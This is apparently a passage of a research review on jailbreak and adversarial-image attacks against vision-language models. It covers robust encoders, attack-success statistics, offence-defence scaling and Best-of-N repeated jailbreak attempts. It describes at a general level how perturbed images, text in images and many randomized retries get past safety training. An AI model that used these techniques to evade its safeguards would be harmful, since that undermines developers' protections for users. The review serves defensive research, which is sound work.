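The most robust models may not always gain most from longer reasoning. Some other versions of the robust encoder, trained with different settings, made InternVL more accurate on perturbed images with almost no reasoning, but less accurate on clean ones. Longer reasoning then helped less. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the improvement that reasoning could have brought.

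Two defences can also overlap, so that adding the second helps little. Malik and colleagues added random noise to images before LLaVA-1.5 processed them. With an ordinary encoder, this greatly improved performance under attack, to about the level of robust models, but it added little with a robust encoder. The noise raised the similarity between the ordinary encoder's representations of perturbed and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. With the robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95. The noise also helped against an attacker who allowed for it, but not against one with full knowledge of the defence.

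Adversarial training of the rest of the model can fail without a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 this way with its ordinary encoder, average accuracy on clean question-answering tests fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero. With a robust encoder, the same training raised accuracy under that attack from 25.9% to 30.2%.

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested a prompt warning that the image might be perturbed. Under attack, the warning raised the captioning score from 1.95 to 3.13 with an ordinary encoder and from 46.57 to 54.52 with a robust one. But an irrelevant sentence raised the robust model's score further, to 58.22. The warning may therefore have helped because the new wording disrupted an attack computed for the original prompt, not because the model heeded it.

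### Tests against visual jailbreaks

McDonald and colleagues measured how often images made a model give a wrong label or produce a forced phrase, not how often it complied with harmful requests. Whether a model identifies an image correctly doesn't determine whether it will refuse a harmful request. No published experiment seems to have varied both the encoder and the length of reasoning while measuring jailbreaks, but several newer studies test parts of the question.

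Malik and colleagues tested robust encoders in LLaVA-1.5 against images designed to make the model produce toxic text. They paired the images with about 1,200 prompts, without asking the model to reason, and counted the toxic answers. Sim-CLIP is another method that fine-tunes the encoder.

| Encoder | Smallest pixel changes | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
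| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Large-scale adversarial training | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| The same, with adversarial training of the VLM | 196 | 252 | 261 |

Large-scale training of the encoder on images and captions protected the model at every attack strength. FARE halved the number of toxic answers under the weakest attack but did worse than the ordinary encoder under the strongest, so light training can fail when an image is changed much more than the training images were. The test measured insults, obscenity and similar text. Producing such text is closer to a jailbreak than mislabelling an image is, but the test doesn't show whether a model would give useful help with a crime.

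*Robust-LLaVA* compares models with different image encoders on image attacks from HADES. The attacks succeeded 62.4% of the time with the ordinary encoder, 55.9% with FARE and 45.4% with the best large-scale encoder. Part of this improvement could come from poorer reading, because accuracy at reading text in clean images fell from 44.1% to 25.1% with the best encoder. Poorer reading can't explain all of it, since the model with Sim-CLIP read just as poorly (24.9%) and the attacks still succeeded 55.8% of the time. An earlier paper, *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), also reported fewer successful jailbreaks after replacing only the encoder.

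Another line of work lets models use image tools, such as object detectors, while they reason. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had seven VLMs solve a harmless visual puzzle with such a tool, then gave them one of 202 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. For comparison, they also tried a text-only turn before the request. The table gives the attack success rates.

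| Model | Direct request | After a text-only turn | After using an image tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2% | 33.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 38.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1% | 38.1% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0% | 44.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 43.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6% | 44.1% | 34.7% |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |

The tool step lowered the rate on every model, while the text-only turn made little difference, so more processing before the answer is not enough by itself. The tool's output hardly mattered, as the rate on the largest Qwen model was still only 25.7% when the researchers replaced that output with a blank or noisy image. Tian and colleagues present evidence that using the tool shifts the model's internal state towards safer behaviour. The puzzle was unrelated to the harmful request, so the benefit didn't come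 from reasoning about whether to refuse, and part of it may be over-refusal.

These results allow a rare comparison of one defence across VLM sizes, though only against non-adaptive attacks. The tool step cut the attack success rate by about a third on all three Qwen models, or by 0.59 to 0.64 in log-odds, so its strength hardly changed between 8 and 235 billion parameters. On Gemma, the reduction was slightly smaller for the larger model (45%) than for the smaller one (52%).

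The first steps of a model's reasoning may matter more for safety than the length of its reasoning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* describes a method that steers those first steps towards safety. On six open multimodal reasoning models, the method reduced attack success by up to 57.6% on JailbreakV-28K and outperformed methods that suppress reasoning or cut it short.

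### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Extra reasoning takes time and money but usually improves ordinary performance too, whereas adversarial training tends to reduce it. In the Attack-Bard tests, the two robust LLaVA models were about 8 points less accurate on clean images than the original. With reasoning, they scored higher than the original did without it, but the original also improved with reasoning and stayed about 10 points ahead.

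Light fine-tuning can reduce accuracy especially sharply. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP, the encoder used in LLaVA-1.5, on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 59.7% for the original, 48.8% after FARE and 34.9% after an older method called TeCoA. Robustness to computed perturbations also doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than the original in most tests of natural changes to images. When Malik and colleagues simulated fog, captioning scores fell by 14% between the lightest and heaviest fog with the ordinary encoder, 84% with FARE and 61% with large-scale adversarial training.

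Better training can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. On clean question-answering tests, Malik and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 54.5% with the ordinary encoder, 48.5% with FARE and 51.9% with the large-scale encoder. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes a lighter method that needs less data and reports little loss of clean accuracy, including on LLaVA.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, adding an ordinary encoder to a robust one raised the captioning score on clean images from 110.4 to 125.9, but lowered the score under attack from 93.2 to 18.1 because the attacker could exploit the ordinary encoder. McDonald and colleagues suggest adversarial training mainly for security applications rather than for every model.

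## Which side gains more as compute and capability grow

Developers can spend more on safety training and guards, attackers can spend more on searching for jailbreaks, and better AI models help both. A single attack success rate is measured at one level of spending on each side, so it can't show which side would gain if both spent more. Almost all the evidence on this question comes from text-only models.

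### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative cost of attacking successfully and of preventing it. Military analysts have often treated it as a fixed ratio, such as $3 million of attack for every $1 million of defence. A fixed ratio implies that doubling both budgets would change nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, drop that assumption and describe a conflict by a function

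E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*),

where *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's and E[*S*] is the attacker's expected success. They measure the balance in two ways. One is to fix a level of success and compare *D* with the smallest *A* that achieves it. The other is to fix the ratio of the investments and see how well the attacker does. Both measures can change as the investments grow.

One of their examples is a program with *V* undiscovered flaws. An attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it too. If both sides search at random and each unit of effort finds one flaw, the expected number of usable flaws is

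E[*S*] = *A* × (*V* − *D*)/*V*,

as long as neither side has found them all. The table shows what happens with 10 flaws and equal effort.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides seldom find the same flaws. The defender benefits later because it eventually finds all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and give four conditions that together are enough to produce it. First, attacks on a fully protected weak point must fail. Second, the defender must be able to fully protect every weak point if it spends enough. Third, the attacker must be able to find a gap when spending is lower. Fourth, one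 gap must be enough for the attack to do some damage.

Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many get through.

Jailbreaks resemble both cases. They clearly meet the conditions about gaps, since an attacker needs only one way through, as *SoK* notes for text-only models. It is less certain that they meet the conditions about full protection, because fixing a software flaw usually removes it, whereas safety training often just makes a harmful answer less likely. The flaw-finding example also assumes that no new flaws appear, but a VLM that learns to follow diagrams or mark objects gives attackers new ways to send a request. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models this problem for text-only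 attacks. In that model, as the number of combinations of attack skills grows, a defender with fixed resources covers a smaller share of them and the attacker does better.

However, automation could help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender gains if both sides tend to discover the same flaws. Attackers and developers who search with similar AI models might well find many of the same jailbreaks.

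### Attack and defence compute for text classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute attackers and defenders each use. They worked mainly with text classifiers that choose between two labels, such as spam and not spam. An attack adds computed text to an input and succeeds if the model's answer changes from correct to wrong, so no judge is needed to decide whether it worked. The Pythia models tested range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion.

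Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam, however, one model was more vulnerable than another, despite being more than 50 times larger. Increasing the compute used for the attack steadily raised its success rate on models of every size.

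Adversarial training worked well on models of all sizes. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because each example takes more compute to produce and train on.

For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task against the compute spent on adversarial training, using logarithmic scales for both. The slope was below 1 for every size, which means that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker can restore the 2% rate by less than doubling its own. But for the same defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack.

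Both results can hold because they describe different changes. Write the attacker's cost as

*A* = *c* × *D*ˢ,

where *D* is defence compute, *s* is the slope and *c* depends on the model's size. This invented example uses a slope of 0.5 and a larger model that costs three times as much to attack.

| Defence compute | Cost of attacking the smaller model | Cost of attacking the larger model |
|---|---|---|
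| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 14 | 42 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 |

On either model, each doubling of defence compute raises the attacker's cost by only 41%, so a developer who keeps training the same model gains less from each added unit of compute. If the developer instead moves from the smaller model with 1 unit of defence to the larger one with 4 units, defence compute rises fourfold and the attacker's cost rises sixfold, so the defender gains. If the larger model had cost only 1.5 times as much to attack with equal defence compute, the attacker's cost would have risen just threefold and the attacker would have gained. In general, the defender gains if *c* grows faster than *D*¹⁻ˢ.

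This is why researchers cite the study by Howe and colleagues for opposite conclusions. Panfilov and colleagues cite it once as evidence that attack compute outpaces defence compute and once as preliminary evidence that larger Qwen2.5 models are harder to attack. The first concerns using more compute on a given model, and the second concerns switching to a larger model. Howe and colleagues say that the attacker has the advantage at every size they studied, but they extrapolate that the defender could eventually take the lead if the shift with model size continues.

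The comparison also omits how often each side has to spend compute. Adversarial training happens once and protects the model against everyone, whereas the attacks in this study were computed separately for each input. The defender is therefore better off than the slopes alone would indicate. A universal jailbreak would reverse this, because an attacker could find it once and use it for many requests.

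Unfamiliar attacks made the slope worse for the defender. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks that add text to the end of the input, then tested them with the added text in other positions. Larger models kept most of their protection when the text came slightly before the end, and smaller ones kept less. When it came at the start, no model size was reliably protected. The researchers also note that training attacks can be generated with less compute, which could improve the slope for the defender.

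### How defence compute grows with model size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used the published data to ask how much defence a model of each size needs. Canale preregistered the reanalysis, fixing the method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes. It covers eight sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale measured defence as the total compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacked examples, until the attack success rate is 10% or less at two consecutive checks. Accuracy on ordinary inputs has to stay within 2 percentage points of its starting value.

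On the spam task, the compute required grew as *N*⁰·⁶⁰, where *N* is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). For a model 10 times larger, this gives

10⁰·⁶⁰ ≈ 4.0.

The larger model therefore needs about four times as much defence compute. If its developer's budget is proportional to the number of parameters, the budget is ten times larger, so the share that goes to defence falls to about 40% of what it was.

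| Model size | Defence compute needed | Range from the 95% interval | Share of a proportional budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | – | 100% of the original share |
| 10× | 4.0× | 2.6× to 6.0× | 40% |
| 100× | 15.8× | 6.9× to 36× | 16% |

The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute is roughly proportional to model size. The defence used about 0.3% of pretraining compute on the smallest model and 0.03% on the largest.

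The exponent was also below 1 on three other tasks, at 0.35 to 0.49, although one of those results was too uncertain to classify. It stayed below 1 when Canale changed the target success rate to 5% or 20%. The main weakness is that training differed with model size. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, with attacks that became stronger more quickly. Canale thinks this probably made defence appear to need more compute on small models than it does, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but their exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

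The result also assumes a fixed attack. Every model faced the same number of search steps, so *N*⁰·⁶⁰ describes how much defence is needed against an attacker who doesn't try harder when the model improves. It can't show whether attack or defence gains more if the attacker's budget grows too.

Training on a weak attack that adds random text did not bring the stronger attack's success rate down to 10% at any model size. The lowest rates were 15% to 35%. The exponent therefore applies only to one defence against one attack, and some defences can't reach the 10% target with any amount of compute tested.

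Canale also proves a general result for developers who must defend against several kinds of attack. If the resources needed for each defence follow a separate power law, the defence with the largest exponent eventually dominates the total, and measurements on small models understate how fast the total will grow. Suppose one defence needs 99 units on a small model and grows as *N*⁰·⁶, while another needs 1 unit and grows as *N*¹·². The second is easy to overlook at first because it is only 1% of the total, but it needs as much as the first on a model about 2,100 times larger.

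### What does not transfer to VLM assistants

These results don't show that defending a VLM assistant takes less compute relative to attacking it as the model grows. A developer can check a classifier's accuracy directly because it gives one of two answers, but an assistant writes open-ended text, and a low attack success rate may come from over-refusal or from a judge's errors. Howe and colleagues included one test of written answers, in which larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 were consistently harder to attack, but they attribute this to the safety training those models had already received.

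Canale's tests also used the same kind of attack for training and evaluation, whereas someone attacking an assistant can switch from altered pixels to written text, misleading context or a sequence of images. The largest model in the reanalysis is small compared with leading VLMs. The compute needed for a visual defence may not depend on the size of the whole model, since developers can train a robust vision encoder separately from the language model.

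### Success under repeated attempts

An attacker can also spend compute by simply trying again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.1% of succeeding, 1,000 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Cutting *p* to 0.01% lowers this to 9.5%, but 10,000 attempts would bring it back to 63%. A defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed therefore loses its effect if attempts become ten times cheaper and the attacker makes ten times as many.

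Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested repeated jailbreak attempts on leading models of the time. They sent many random variations of 159 harmful requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. In the visual test, the request appeared as text in an image whose appearance changed between attempts. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 7,200 attempts.

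| Model | ASR with images |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% |

Image jailbreaks succeeded less often than typed ones on every model. On GPT-4o, the same number of text attempts succeeded for 87% of requests. In each of the three same-company pairs, the model that generally scores higher on capability tests was harder to jailbreak. This fits the view that capability protects models, but three pairs is a small sample.

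Repetition works only if each attempt has some chance of success. Sending Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same plain images 500 times produced no harmful answers. The variations matter because they give the model many slightly different inputs to get wrong.

If every request had a 0.1% chance per attempt, 7,200 attempts would succeed for 99.9% of them. The measured rates are much lower and rise more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that they roughly follow a power law,

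−ln(ASR) = *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the type of input. The next table compares the two curves for an invented attack that succeeds on 25% of requests after 100 attempts, with *b* = 0.3.

| Attempts | Every request equally easy | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 50% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 71% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. Each request follows the simple formula, but *p* varies greatly between requests. The easy ones succeed early, and the average then depends on a shrinking group of very hard ones. The average follows a power law if enough requests have *p* close to zero. Llama 3 8B, a text-only model, had no such group. Every request eventually succeeded, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

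The power law lets testers estimate risk without making every attempt. Using the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the final image results with an average error of 6.3 percentage points. Their predictions tended to be too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how *p* varies between requests and uses this to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100. The average error on text-only attacks was 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method.

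Predictions over longer ranges are less certain. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested text-only models with up to 10,000 attempts per request and argues that the exponent isn't constant. In Biroli's model, the exponent slowly increases with the number of attempts, so a fixed power law would underestimate what a very persistent attacker can do. This would also explain why the earlier forecasts were too low for some models, although Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

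Repeated attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. Feng and colleagues describe two text-only attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. One was less successful on the first attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. For VLMs, *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (2026) reports that success generally rose over five attempts, often most in the first few. Developers can therefore learn little from a single-attempt benchmark about how often a determined attacker would succeed.

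Judge errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly reports success 1% of the time would report at least one success in 100 attempts for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a text-only test in which repeating unchanged requests 100 times gave a success rate of 100% under a keyword rule and 50% under a model-based judge.

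Companies that host their models can limit repeated jailbreak attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, however many attempts the attacker planned. Opening more accounts would raise the total chance, so the protection depends on how easily the company can link those accounts. Nobody can impose such a limit on a model the attacker runs on their own computer.

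### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that people will become less able to jailbreak models as the models improve. They assume a human attacker's score stays at 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test they use to measure capability, and apply the typical relationship they found in text-only experiments between attack success and the capability gap between attacker and target. The table uses the formula from the earlier worked example to compare this fixed attacker with an AI attacker that always scores as well as its target.

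| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR, fixed human attacker | Predicted ASR, equally capable AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 94% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 79% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 51% | 80% |
| 0.98 | 17% | 80% |

The human attacker's success rate falls quickly once the target is more capable than the human, while the AI attacker's stays constant because the gap between it and the target is always zero. If the attacker's model instead stayed a fixed distance behind the target in log-odds, its success rate would also be constant, but lower. For a distance of 1, the formula gives 41%.

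The forecast is based on experiments with AI attackers, not human ones. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and can reuse a successful trick on other requests. Predictions for scores such as 0.98 are especially uncertain because, near the top of the scale, a few questions make a large difference to the log-odds.

A more basic objection to the forecast is that few serious attackers will work without AI. In the same experiments, stronger models were better attackers. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that each much stronger open model increases the risk to systems already in use, and they recommend that companies retest their deployed systems whenever such a model is released. The forecast is therefore best read as a prediction about unaided people. It implies that companies will have to rely more on automated testing, because human testers will miss weaknesses that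 AI attackers can find.

Developers can use strong attackers as well. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking language model against several defending ones at the same time. Both sides improved, and defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against attackers that didn't learn. A developer whose model is better than those available to the public can find and fix some weaknesses before anyone else can look for them. This advantage shrinks as publicly available models catch up.

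### Three possible futures

Defence would gain the advantage if the resources needed to break the newest model with the newest attack grew faster than those needed to defend it. This would require defences to work against attacks missing from the training data, including new kinds of image. Developers would also need to keep better models for generating attacks than the public has, and to stop people from making thousands of attempts. The shift with model size that Howe and colleagues found would have to continue in much larger models and apply to images.

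Under parity, attack and defence improve at about the same rate. New visual abilities would create weaknesses, developers would close them at a similar pace, and the success rate of the best current attacks would stay roughly level. Harm could still increase. If people used the models ten times as much and the same share of use was malicious, there would be ten times as many successful jailbreaks, and each might give more useful help because the model was more capable.

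Attackers gain more if new abilities create weaknesses faster than developers can find them. This would be more likely if attacks take little money or effort to attempt, capable open models are available, and the same jailbreak works for many requests. Developers could still respond by restricting access or blocking a larger share of harmless requests, but the attack success rate would not measure the resulting loss to legitimate users.

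These futures could coexist. Developers might nearly eliminate attacks that display harmful text in an image while falling behind on attacks that use several images or long conversations. Attackers and defenders could then look evenly matched on average across all attacks, even though they were not evenly matched on either kind.

Whether attack or defence gains more overall matters most for hosted models that developers keep updating. These developers can retrain the model, replace a guard and ban suspicious accounts, so the outcome depends on whether their improvements keep up with the attackers'. A model left unchanged after deployment becomes easier to attack in all three futures, because attackers' tools improve while its defences stay the same. Even if defence is winning overall, the benefit goes to newer systems, though the operator of an older model can restore some protection by adding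 a new guard without changing the model.

Open-weight models are the hardest to defend. Anyone who has the weights can compute attacks directly on the model, make unlimited attempts and remove its safety training. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Better refusals may still stop casual misuse, and companies that build services on open models can add their own guards. Against a skilled attacker, though, the main protection is the limit on what the model can do, and that protection weakens as open models become more capable.
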